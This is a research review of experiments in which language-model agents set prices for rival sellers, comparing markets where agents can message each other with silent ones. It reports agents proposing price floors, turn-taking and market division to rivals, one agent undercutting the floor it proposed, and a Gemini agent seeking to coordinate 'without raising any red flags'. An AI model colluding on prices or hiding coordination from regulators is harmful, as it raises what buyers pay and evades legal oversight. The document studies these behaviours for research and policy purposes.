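# Price agreements between rival language-model agents that can send each other messages

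## Cartels, prices and language-model agents: the basics

A price agreement between language-model agents is a deal about what to charge, reached through written messages between AI programs that set prices for competing sellers. Researchers have seen such deals form in simulated markets. *Shall We Team Up* (2024) describes a simulation in which two language models each ran a firm and could exchange messages before setting their prices, with no instructions on what to discuss. In round 20, Firm 2 suggested that both could earn more by trying different price points while keeping "a reasonable price difference", and Firm 1 agreed.

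Two human sales managers who had this exchange by email would have reason to worry about the competition authorities. Whether the same applies to two programs, or to the companies that run them, depends on exactly what the programs did, so precise terms matter.

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly toward a goal. In each round it reads the results of the last one, sets a price or places a bid, and perhaps writes a message. (Lawyers also use "agent" for a person with authority to act for another, whom this report calls a legal agent.) The prompt is the text the model receives before it acts. It contains the model's instructions, its goal and usually some record of earlier rounds. Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, used the prompt to instruct each of two GPT-4 agents to maximise its own profit, and added that the game was not zero-sum. A message channel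 is any means for rival agents to send each other text, such as chat, email or a forum. In one version of the same experiment, each agent could speak up to three times per round, on any topic, before prices were due.

A cartel is a group of rivals that agree to limit the competition between them, usually over price, output or customers. The agreement is explicit, meaning that one seller makes a proposal and another accepts it in words. Sellers can sometimes achieve some of the same effect without any proposal. If each has learned that rivals respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, prices may stay high. This is tacit coordination, called "tacit collusion" in most of the economics literature.

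### A market with two sellers

The market that Han and colleagues built is small enough to work through by hand. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, two brands of lemonade, say, and each unit costs 2 to make. A firm that charges p while its rival charges p' sells

1400 − 200p + 100p'

units. So a firm that raises its price by 1 loses 200 sales. The rival picks up 100 of them, and the other 100 disappear from the market. The firm's profit is its margin times its sales, (p − 2)(1400 − 200p + 100p').

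Suppose first that each firm looks after itself and takes the other's price as given. A higher price earns more on each unit and sells fewer units, and profit peaks where the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives 1800 − 400p + 100p' = 0, or

p = 4.5 + p'/4.

The best price against a rival charging 8 is therefore 6.5. The best price against 6.5 is 6.125, and against 6.125 it is about 6.03. The sequence continues down towards 6, the competitive price, where the best response to 6 is also 6. At that price, each firm sells 800 units at a margin of 4 and earns 3,200 per period.

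Now suppose the firms set one price together to maximise their joint profit. When both charge p, each sells 1400 − 100p units and earns (p − 2)(1400 − 100p). This profit is highest at p = 8, the cartel price, where each firm sells 600 units at a margin of 6 and earns 3,600. Buyers pay a third more and get a quarter fewer units than when the firms set prices separately.

The agreement is hard to sustain because, under the formula, a firm's most profitable response to a rival's price of 8 is to charge 6.5. A firm that promises 8 and charges 6.5 sells 900 units at a margin of 4.5 and earns 4,050, while the profit of the rival that kept its word drops to 2,700. Breaking the agreement in this way is called defection.

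| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 8 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 6.5 | 8 | 4,050 | 2,700 |
| 8 | 6 | 2,400 | 4,000 |

If the firms met only once, the deal would not hold, because each would do better by breaking it whatever the other did. It can hold if they meet repeatedly. Let d be the value today of one unit of next period's profit. It is below 1 because firms are impatient and the market may not exist next period. Suppose one defection ends cooperation for good, so that both firms go back to 6 and stay there.

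A firm that keeps the deal earns 3,600 in every period, which is worth 3,600/(1 − d) in total. A firm that defects earns 4,050 once and 3,200 ever after, worth 4,050 + 3,200d/(1 − d). Keeping the deal pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives

3,600 ≥ 4,050(1 − d) + 3,200d,

which simplifies to 850d ≥ 450. The deal holds only if d is at least 450/850, or about 0.53.

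Sellers that reset their prices every week hardly discount next week's profit, so by this test they should have no trouble running a cartel. But the calculation assumes that both firms have already settled on 8, that each expects the other to charge it, and that the punishment always follows. A real cartel has to bring all of that about, which leaves it with three problems.

A cartel has to choose a price, and others besides the cartel price can last. At 7 each firm earns 3,500, which gives it three quarters of the possible gain over competition. Cheating is also much less tempting at 7, so the deal holds once d reaches about 0.27. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2023) report in *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* that GPT-4 agents without a message channel ended up near this point. With many workable prices, the sellers must settle on the same one. This is harder when their costs differ, since the price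 and division of sales that maximise joint profit may then leave the less efficient firm worse off.

A cartel's members have to trust one another. A firm that raises its price to 8 while its rival is still at 6 earns 2,400 for that period instead of 3,200, so nobody wants to go first. A promise doesn't remove the risk, and the rival learns from it exactly which price to undercut. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs in which three language models ran competing vending machines and bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a price floor of $2.15, below which none of them would sell. The others accepted, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

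Finally, the cartel has to respond to defection strongly enough to make it unprofitable, which economists call enforcement. In the two-firm market, a single period back at a price of 6 costs the defector 400, less than the 450 it gained, so that response never deters defection. Two periods are enough only if d is about 0.67 or higher. The price war also costs the punisher as much per period as it costs the defector. Forgiveness therefore looks attractive to every firm after a defection, but a rival that expects to be forgiven has little reason to keep to the agreement.

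### What talk does for people

The formula doesn't include messages. A promise to charge 8 doesn't change any number in the table, and no court will enforce a cartel contract, so the threshold is 0.53 whether or not the firms communicate. Economists have therefore had trouble determining how much communication should help a cartel, beyond plausibly helping sellers settle on one of the many possible prices.

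Court records can't settle the matter either, because they cover only detected cartels. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who can talk and reads every message. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, ran such an experiment with 168 students at the University of Exeter, in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. There were 300 simulated consumers, each of whom would buy one unit at a price of up to 100. Production cost nothing. The firm with the lowest price served all the consumers, and firms that tied for lowest shared the profit. In most sessions, the students first played 29 periods without communicating, then 24 periods in which they could type messages to their whole group for a minute before each pricing decision.

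Competition in this market is much fiercer than with the two lemonades, because undercutting by a single unit wins all the customers. The average selling prices were these:

| Firms in the market | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

All 24 markets had higher prices in the talking phase. The increase was largest in markets with four firms. Pairs already kept prices fairly high without talking, and larger groups found it hard to maintain an agreement even when they could chat.

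On the standard theory, an eight-firm cartel should have been impossible in this market, with or without talk, yet prices with talk averaged fifty times those without. A cartel member gets 1/n of the profit and a defector gets practically all of it, so a deal among n firms is stable only if d, the chance of a further period, is at least (n − 1)/n. For eight firms that is 0.875, but from the 21st period of a phase on, the chance was only 5/6, or about 0.83.

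The chat logs give some idea of how the students did it, and their behaviour fits the three problems well. They settled on a price almost at once. Somebody proposed 100, the others agreed, and in 14 of the 24 markets every firm charged 100 in the first period with chat. Five markets used rotation instead. One firm would charge 99 and take all the sales while the rest charged 100, and in the next period another firm would take its turn. Fonseca and Normann found no defections from these turn-taking deals.

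Students sometimes undercut the common price of 100, and they mostly used the chat to repair the agreement. One apologised for undercutting and offered to let the other have the low price next time. Threats were rare and tended to come after someone had undercut. In 21 cases a market slipped from 100 to 99, and in ten of those the price stayed at 99 or above in the next period. But leniency did not always save the agreement. One group of eight held 100 for twelve periods, until a firm went to 99. It apologised and the others let it pass, but in the next period it undercut again, as did at least one other firm. Two more rounds of warnings and promises followed before two firms charged zero. The price averaged 38.4 for the rest of the session, and the cartel did not re-form.

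Fonseca and Normann also ran six four-firm markets in the opposite order, with talk first and then silence. Prices in the silent phase averaged 67.0, against 6.0 in four-firm markets where the firms had not yet talked. Practice alone doesn't explain this, since groups that played two silent phases in a row averaged only 5.7 in the second. There were only six markets and they differed widely (the p-value is 0.055), so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the 61-point gap suggests that firms can keep to an understanding they reached by talking after they can no longer talk.

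Unlike these students, real cartel members take a risk when they talk, and they may choose their words accordingly. Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2022; journal version 2023), in *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion*, allowed chat in every market and varied the risk instead. Three firms sold differentiated products, with a competitive price of 3 and a cartel price of 9. Each firm earned 100 points per round when all charged 3 and 180 when all charged 9, while the best defection against rivals charging 9 earned 322. The same calculation as before gives a threshold of 142/222, or 0.64. After 25 guaranteed rounds, the chance of another round was two-thirds, just above that threshold. In 23 markets the firms could talk freely. In the other 50, a fourth participant played the competition authority. An investigation began with a 10 percent chance in each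 round, or whenever a firm reported the cartel, and the authority could then read the chat and impose fines.

The average price was 8.84 without fines, very nearly the cartel price, and 6.64 with them. The chat opened only in the second round. In the markets without fines, the average price jumped from 6.29 to 8.46 as soon as the firms could talk. In the markets with fines, it stayed at 6.03, where the firms also talked, but about other things or in hints.

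To measure the difference, Andres and colleagues had an algorithm sort the words of the chats into 25 topics, and they counted a topic as explicit if the number 9 was among its ten most typical words. Explicit topics made up 32 percent of the conversation without fines and 9 percent with them, while hints rose from 4 percent to 10. Some firms talked about product quality as an excuse for charging more, and others vaguely suggested raising prices. The hints don't seem to have raised prices. Among the markets that faced fines, prices averaged 7.01 in those with more explicit talk than the median and 6.27 in the rest, but more hinting went with slightly lower prices, if anything.

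This last comparison is weaker evidence than the one between markets with and without fines. Participants chose how openly to talk, and groups that named a price may also have been more determined to keep to it. By the study's estimate, the change in wording accounts for less than a fifth of the effect of fines on prices, and the margin of error includes zero. However, a later experiment by Andres had a similar result. Talk raised prices only when it was very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave, and the effect vanished when participants expressly distanced themselves from the conversation.

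Competition law makes much the same distinction. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union target agreements and similar arrangements between firms. Sellers that merely watch and follow each other's prices generally violate neither. A ban on parallel pricing would be very hard to obey, because a seller can hardly set a sensible price without looking at what its rivals charge, but any firm can obey a ban on making deals.

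## What changes when rival agents can send messages

An experimenter can measure the effect of a message channel by running a market with and without it and keeping everything else the same. Only a few teams have done this with language-model agents, mostly on a small scale, and their results are mixed.

### GPT-4 in the two-firm market

In 2023, Han and colleagues compared agents with and without messages in the market with a competitive price of 6 and a cartel price of 8. Both firms ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Each agent saw its own results and its rival's prices for the last 20 rounds. Every 20 rounds it also reviewed averages going back as far as 400 rounds and rewrote its strategy. To let the agents send messages, the researchers changed only the part of the prompt that explains how a round works. Their one example of a message was "Smart agents are awesome!", which gives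 little hint that the firms might discuss prices.

The silent pairs' prices hovered near 6, climbed to 8, and then, after some undercutting, settled at about 7, halfway between the two benchmarks. The talking pair did much less of this searching. The two agents were discussing prices within the first 20 rounds and charged between 6 and 8 from early on. They often told each other about a price change before making it, which Han and colleagues think built trust and made a price war less likely. After about 1,000 rounds, both were charging close to 8.

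Han and colleagues also measured how quickly coordination became stable, which they defined as both firms keeping their prices between 6 and 8 for 100 rounds in a row, with a mean change of less than 0.5. This happened within 50 rounds when the firms could talk and took more than 300 when they couldn't. The further rise towards 8 was much slower. It added little for the firms, which get most of the gain from coordinating at a price of 7, but buyers pay a seventh more at 8 than at 7.

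Messaging also made prices less steady, which seems odd if its purpose is to agree on a price. Han and colleagues saved the run at round 400 and continued it with and without the message channel. Without the channel, the agents stopped looking for anything better, and prices levelled off at once and stayed flat. With it, the agents kept trying small changes, which slowly pushed the price up.

This evidence is thin. The appendix lists only one full run with talk, of 1,200 rounds, and the version with the later ban reuses its first 400 rounds. "Under 50 against over 300" therefore compares one talking pair with a few silent ones. All the results so far also come from agents whose prompt included a sentence encouraging them to explore their prices. When Han and colleagues left that sentence out, silent agents barely moved their prices in 400 rounds. When they told the agents to price aggressively,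 periods of coordination alternated with price wars. They tried neither prompt with the channel open, so it's unclear whether talk would have helped agents that were less willing to experiment or that priced more aggressively.

*Shall We Team Up*, the 2024 follow-up, describes five runs per setting, which gives some protection against a fluke in one run. It shares several authors, the market and the GPT-4 version with the earlier study, so its results are weak evidence about other models. The agents that could talk made explicit price agreements within the first 30 rounds. At first they discussed broad ranges or avoided naming prices, and later they agreed on specific figures. Prices began to rise after round 30 and ended near 8. When the researchers closed the channel after round 400, prices settled between 7 and 8 over the next 200 rounds, so the agents may have kept some of their gains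 from talking.

When the prompt encouraged cooperation, the agents reached the cartel price in about 200 rounds, and their prices fluctuated less on the way. Two agents running GPT-3.5, a weaker model, set disorderly prices and never reached a stable level, even though they could send each other messages. Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old, but they established the pattern that later researchers expected to find.

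### The same market in English and Portuguese

Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, did not find it in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026). They rebuilt Han's market with two newer models: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted in English or Portuguese, and Sabiá-3, which the Brazilian company Maritaca AI trained for Portuguese. The table compares silent and talking pairs whose prompts all included the encouragement to explore.

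| Model and language | Median prices, silent | Median prices, with talk | Mean profits, silent | Mean profits, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 7.30 and 7.30 | 6.79 and 6.82 | 3,331 and 3,411 | 3,076 and 3,094 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 8.30 and 8.30 | 4.95 and 5.44 | 3,555 and 3,560 | 2,704 and 2,753 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.01 and 8.90 | 7.02 and 7.21 | 4,413 and 2,208 | 3,105 and 3,093 |

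When the agents could send messages, five of the six firms had a lower median price, and the sixth firm's median rose by one cent. Combined profits fell in all three pairs. The Portuguese-speaking Gemini agents, which had charged more than the cartel price without messages, ended up below the competitive price of 6 with them.

When the agents could talk, Gemini had higher prices and profits in English than in Portuguese, according to Neves and Bussmann's table. They write the opposite in their text, but the table looks right. At prices of 4.95 and 5.44, the demand formula gives sales of 954 and 807 units, close to the median sales of 951 and 805 listed in the annex.

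The conversations may explain part of the result. In round 17 of the English run, one Gemini agent asked whether the other had considered colluding on price. The two then agreed to raise prices by only 5 to 10 cents in the next round, and to accept a deviation of up to 15 cents if the firm explained it afterwards. By round 25 they were assuring each other that explicit collusion wasn't the goal. In round 119 one of them said that sharing pricing information might look like collusion, and asked for another way to coordinate "without raising any red flags". Neves and Bussmann attribute the talking pairs' slow start to this caution, with prices taking about 150 rounds to get past 6.

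That slow start also affects the comparison with the GPT-4 experiments. Han and colleagues looked at where prices ended up, whereas a median over the whole run includes the early rounds, so it would be lower for a pair whose prices rose slowly and finished high. But the slow start can't be the whole explanation, because 150 slow rounds out of about 400 are too few to put the median below 6. The Portuguese-speaking Gemini agents must have kept prices below 6 for much longer. Chance may also have contributed, because Neves and Bussmann discuss one representative run per setting, and runs differ. Their results show that opening a channel doesn't reliably raise prices, even in the market where researchers first saw it do so, but they don't show that talk lowers prices in general.

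### Sellers facing buyers that can refuse

In these two-firm markets, a formula determines how much buyers purchase. They buy a little less when the price goes up, and they never bargain. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) instead used language models as both buyers and sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. In a double auction, which works similarly to a stock exchange, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an ask.

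Five seller agents each had a cost of $80 per lot of metal, and five buyer agents each valued a lot at $100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. Trades took place at the midpoint between the bid and the ask, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 gave a price of $93. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and were told to maximize their company's profit. In ten sessions, each seller could send the other sellers a message every round, which they read in the next round. In another ten, sellers couldn't message each other. The prompt didn't suggest a use for the messages, but Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take the mere presence of a channel as a nudge towards collusion.

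The table gives the averages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. Its last three rows come from a comparison of models in which all sellers had the channel.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Total profit of the sellers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with messages | 90.52 (88.06–92.87) | 450.60 (380.92–521.33) |
| GPT-4.1, without messages | 87.71 (86.18–89.69) | 612.82 (385.01–919.44) |
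| GPT-4.1, mixed buyers | 91.44 (89.57–93.22) | 602.57 (473.84–746.23) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mixed buyers | 88.63 (86.33–90.97) | 536.31 (462.54–613.29) |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mixed buyers | 89.37 (87.82–90.97) | 638.31 (451.87–811.71) |

The trade price was 2.81 higher when agents could send each other messages. Agrawal and colleagues call the prices significantly higher. The two intervals overlap, which doesn't by itself rule out a real difference, but a rough calculation from their widths puts the gap at about 1.85 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. These sessions therefore suggest, but don't establish, that messages raised the trade price.

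The benchmark is also imprecise. Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 as the competitive price because it is midway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, all ten could trade at any price from 80 to 100. A price of 90 splits the gains evenly, so an average of 90.52 could simply mean that the sellers bargained slightly better than the buyers.

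The asking prices are better evidence of coordination. Sellers that could send messages asked for more than 90 throughout the session, and their asks moved closer together over time. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than 90 after the first ten rounds. A separate language model read each seller's private reasoning, but not the messages, and scored it from 1 to 4 for signs of coordination. Sellers that could send messages scored higher, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because sellers that receive messages from rivals will naturally mention those rivals when they plan.

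Yet the sellers with the channel earned less. Dividing total profit by the average margin per trade suggests that they made roughly 43 trades (450.60 at 10.52 each), while sellers without the channel made about 79 (612.82 at 7.71 each). A session had room for 150. The sellers who could talk seem to have held out for prices that buyers wouldn't pay, and lost many sales as a result. The profit intervals are very wide, so the difference in profit may be partly chance, but the results show no sign of a cartel that enriched its members. If anything, buyers and sellers both lost, because trades that would have benefited both sides didn't happen.

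Results varied with the models used, so one shouldn't read too much into any single setting. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, which more readily lowered their asks to get a trade. The mixed group made the highest total profit, at a price just below 90, though the intervals again overlap. Changing the buyers mattered about as much as the message channel did. GPT-4.1 sellers with messages earned 450.60 when all the buyers were GPT-4.1 agents, and 602.57 when the experiment also included Claude buyers.

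### More sellers and newer models

The AI company Anthropic has since tested larger groups, using a pricing game for three to eight agents described in its August 2026 post *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. All of the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each pursued its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to coordinate almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

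Anthropic then removed all direct channels. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board where sellers listed their offers.

It's hard to tell from this how much difference the channel made. Anthropic doesn't report prices or profits for either condition, a competitive benchmark, how many times it ran the game, or which models played. These omissions matter most for the silent condition. Sellers with equal costs and identical products would also charge identical prices under full competition, at or very near their cost, so matching to the penny is a sign of coordination only if the matched price is well above cost. The price floors are easier to interpret because the agents put them in words, but a floor could be set anywhere above cost.

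Anthropic attributes this to conformity. Copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choice, which helps them settle on a common price without much bargaining. The same tendency can also destroy cooperation. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could also communicate played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which ruined their rewards.

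Better data on groups of more than two sellers would be valuable. In the Exeter experiment with students, talk raised prices far more in markets with four firms than in pairs. If language models are similar, a message channel would have a larger effect with more firms than it did in the two-firm experiments. The auction study is the work with published prices and more than two sellers, but its buyers could resist.

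An agent with a message channel receives proposals, but it also reads more text, spends longer on the problem, and is reminded every round that it can talk to its rival. Any of these might affect its prices. None of the pricing experiments above includes a control group whose messages had nothing to do with the market. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies repeated games other than pricing, tries to separate the effect of a message's strategic content from the effect of generic text. It concludes that non-binding messages make play more stable.

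*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) proposes a further check for an online market where sellers can make public announcements. The check measures how much an announcement reveals about the seller's later behavior. In one version of that market, standard theory predicts that announcements reveal nothing, so any link between announcements and behavior would come from the models' habits rather than their incentives. The same measure would help in a pricing experiment, where agents may agree to raise prices and then ignore the agreement.

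### How high prices go in silence

All of these comparisons depend on what agents do when they can't send messages, and the evidence on that is much better. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let agents communicate only through their prices. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. They knew their own costs but not how demand worked, and they saw the results of the last 100 periods. After each period, each agent wrote notes for its own later use, which its rival never saw. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination.

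With a production cost of 1, the study's demand formula implies a competitive price of about 1.47 and a cartel price of about 1.92. Fish and colleagues tried two prompts with GPT-4, in 21 runs each. With one, which reminded the agent that pricing below its competitor usually sells more units, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods. The other, which only repeated that profit was what mattered, led to considerably higher prices, sometimes above the cartel price, and total profits close to the maximum. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the second prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the cartel price.

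The agents' private notes help explain how they did this without talking. Of the 88,419 sentences that the GPT-4 agents wrote as plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price averaged 0.039 higher, around 5 percent of the cartel's margin. When they inserted a plan to undercut the rival instead, the price fell by about as much. Notes about avoiding a price war can evidently lead an agent to charge more, even when its rival hasn't threatened to retaliate. This effect is too small to account for all of the gap.

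Prices were quite different in other markets where agents could not send messages, so there is no single baseline for judging every pair that could. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports prices near the monopoly level under some set-ups and at the competitive level under others. Coordination was harder when agents could see rivals' prices and received summaries of past prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a recent closed-source model produced a price elevation of 57 percent when the agents were identical and patient, and of minus 29 percent when they were short-sighted.

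A high price isn't always a sign of coordination either. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran eight sessions of Fish's game with GPT-5.2. The average price was above the cartel price, but the average profit was only 27 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, and only two sessions looked like a cartel. Some models seem to have misread the market. Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which shouldn't affect a strategic plan any more than a change of currency would. Agents running on the small open model Qwen3-8B then moved from far above the cartel price to roughly that price. Tran and Yu also forced one agent in each market to cut its price. Of the nine untrained pricing agents they tested this way, only one punished the cut.

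### Speed, level and a written record

Two silent agents can already charge 1.79 in a market with a cartel price of 1.92, so talk can't raise the price much further. It could still matter because it gets sellers to a high price sooner. The GPT-4 agents needed under 50 rounds with talk and over 300 without, and Anthropic's agents had price floors in place by round 3. How much this matters depends on how often sellers change their prices. 300 rounds take less than two weeks for a seller that reprices hourly, but nearly six years for a shop that reprices weekly, and most markets will have changed completely by then. Talk doesn't always save time, however. The cautious agents in Neves and Bussmann's market spent about 150 rounds getting past the competitive price.

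The evidence on price levels is weaker. GPT-4 agents' prices rose from about 7 to nearly 8, the auction sellers gained a few dollars per trade but lost sales, and the Gemini agents mostly charged less. Fish and colleagues suspect that messages would make their own results more extreme, and they point to an Andon Labs simulation in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. This is plausible, but nobody has yet published a comparison of their market with and without messages. Messages might even raise profits while lowering prices. In the sessions where GPT-5.2 agents priced above the cartel level, agreeing on a lower price would have benefited both firms and their customers. A large price increase is most plausible in markets with four or more sellers, where human sellers struggled to keep prices high without communicating.

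The most certain difference is that messages leave a record of what the sellers proposed to each other. Silent agents may also leave writing behind, such as the private notes in Fish's experiment, but those notes contain no offer that a rival could accept. A message log can show who proposed a price floor, who agreed, and in which round, but it is a poor guide to the harm. In Neves and Bussmann's English runs, the firms that exchanged messages bargained over price increases and discussed how to avoid suspicion, yet they charged about 50 cents less than the silent firms.

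## What the agents agree on: price floors, turns and divided markets

Most deals agents propose to rivals take one of three forms. Under a price floor, the agents promise not to sell below a minimum price. In a rotation, they take turns winning sales or bids. In a market division, each agent keeps to certain products, customers or places. All three can raise what buyers pay, but they differ in what the agents have to monitor, how an agent can cheat and who gains.

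A price floor is the easiest agreement to propose because it takes only one number. But it doesn't settle who gets the customers, so a member can still win sales by going slightly below it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it undercut its own $2.15 floor by a cent. The members therefore have to see what buyers pay after any discounts. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), three vending-machine agents formed a cartel they called the Bay Street Triumvirate, and it collapsed when one of them found another undercutting. A floor also favours sellers with low costs, which earn more on every unit at a given price.

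Rotation settles who gets the customers for the current turn. It suits auctions, where one bidder usually wins and the others can find out who it was. The gains even out if every turn is worth about the same, but an agent has to let a rival make the sale today and rely on getting its own turn later.

Sellers that divide a market don't need to agree on a price. Each is the only seller in its part of the market and sets its own price there, so the members only have to watch for rivals selling in someone else's part. The hard part is agreeing on a split. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) gives the example of two AI companies that agree that one will serve only businesses and the other only consumers. US courts treat such agreements as illegal "per se", meaning that they don't weigh any claimed benefits.

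### What a turn is worth

Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 40, and one buyer bids 90 for a single unit every round. The lower ask wins, and the price is the midpoint between the bid and that ask. If competition drives the ask down to 40, the price is 65 and the winner earns 25. Each seller wins half the time, so each averages 12.5 a round.

Now suppose one seller asks 70 and the other asks 71, and they swap asks every round. The price is 80 and the winner earns 40, so each seller averages 20 per round. The buyer pays 15 more per round, all of which goes to the sellers.

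The seller whose turn it is to lose has a reason to cheat. By asking 69, it could sell at 79.50 and earn 39.50 instead of nothing. Let d again be the value today of one unit of next round's profit, and suppose that one defection ends the rotation for good. Waiting brings 40 in the next round and in every second round after that, which is worth 40d/(1 − d²) today. Cheating brings 39.50 now and an average of 12.50 in every later round, which is worth 39.5 + 12.5d/(1 − d). Waiting is more profitable only if d is at least about 0.80.

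If both sellers instead asked 70 every time and let chance pick the winner, the threshold would be lower, at about 0.72, since neither would face a round it couldn't win. Rotation takes more patience, but it makes cheating easier to detect. When chance picks the winner, a seller that sees only who won can't tell three unlucky draws from three secret price cuts, whereas under rotation a sale out of turn reveals cheating at once. This may partly explain why Fonseca and Normann saw no defections from the turn-taking deals in their student markets.

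Two of the assumptions favour the cartel. The first is that the game has no known end. If the sellers knew which round was last, the one due to lose it would risk no later turn by breaking the agreement. The second is that the buyer keeps bidding 90, although it would pay 70 instead of 80 if it cut its bid to 70.

### An auction with an open chat

Agents proposed both price floors and taking turns in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an auction experiment that the user lechmazur posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. They submitted sealed bids and asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its bid and ask. Agents could see past trades but not their competitors' current bids. Each aimed to maximise its total profit over the session. According to the prompt, the agent was purely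 an execution algorithm and another system handled risk checks.

The agents also had a chat, described in the prompt as similar to WhatsApp. Any agent could write to any other, buyer or seller, publicly or in private. The prompt included instructions for sending a message, and for staying silent by sending an empty one, but no suggestions about what to write.

Many of the agents used their messages to propose deals. DeepSeek R1, as a seller, wrote "Propose min ask at 70 USD to protect profits". GPT-4o offered another seller a rotation: "This round: you set 71, I set 70 → I win. Next round … you win." With three buyers in the market, a seller who lost a turn could sometimes still make a sale. Grok 4 suggested that the sellers take turns trading with the highest bidder, so that each would get a share of the best deals.

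OpenAI's o3 model then read the logs and gave each agent an "illegality score" out of 10. The table groups the models by developer and shows how often each one scored 7 or more.

| Developer | Model | Share of games scored 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 75% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Mini Beta, high reasoning | 30% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta, no reasoning | 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 71% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 26% |
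| OpenAI | o4-mini | 62% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 51% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 23% |
| Alibaba | Qwen-3 235B | 57% |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 47% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, no reasoning | 36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 32% |

Models that reason at length before answering mostly scored higher. DeepSeek R1 reached 71 percent, while DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason this way, reached 26 percent. Grok 3 Mini is an exception. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the table's 2025 results are weak evidence about the agents a company might use now.

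### Cartel or ordinary bargain?

The percentages deserve less weight because a high score doesn't always mean a cartel. In some of the games that lechmazur presents as collusion, a seller and a buyer were settling a price between themselves, as in "I'll ask 70, you bid 70." A seller and a buyer aren't rivals, so their agreement on a price is ordinary trade, not a conspiracy. Claude agents traded this way in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where they posted listings for people with things to swap or sell, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals.

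The problem is clearest in a set of games in which sellers could message only buyers, and buyers only sellers. Claude Opus 4 still scored 9 for repeatedly arranging to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, which gave a price of 52. DeepSeek R1 scored 10 for telling a buyer to bid 50 against its own ask of 14, so that they would trade at 32 and undercut the other sellers. Cartels exist to prevent such undercutting. These private arrangements may still be a way to trade ahead of others, since an extreme bid and ask are more likely to be matched with each other. A real exchange might well forbid them, but that would be a different offence from forming a cartel and would harm different people.

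The scorer also seems to have mistaken a buyer for a seller. DeepSeek V3 scored 9 for a message proposing that it set an ask of 49 and the recipient a bid of 49. o3 labelled the recipient another seller, but sellers in this auction don't bid. Some high scores also went to agents whose quoted messages contain only appeals, with no sign that anyone accepted. One DeepSeek R1 agent scored 10 for messages that included a proposed minimum ask of 66, which is cartel language but only a dollar above the cost of 65.

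lechmazur doesn't report how many high scores rest on deals with buyers, or any check of o3's judgments by a person. A model that bargained eagerly with buyers could therefore have risen up the table without ever approaching a rival. The quotations are better evidence than the scores. They include floors or rotations proposed to fellow sellers by models from all seven developers in the table. Agrawal and colleagues avoided the ambiguity in their own auction by letting sellers message only other sellers.

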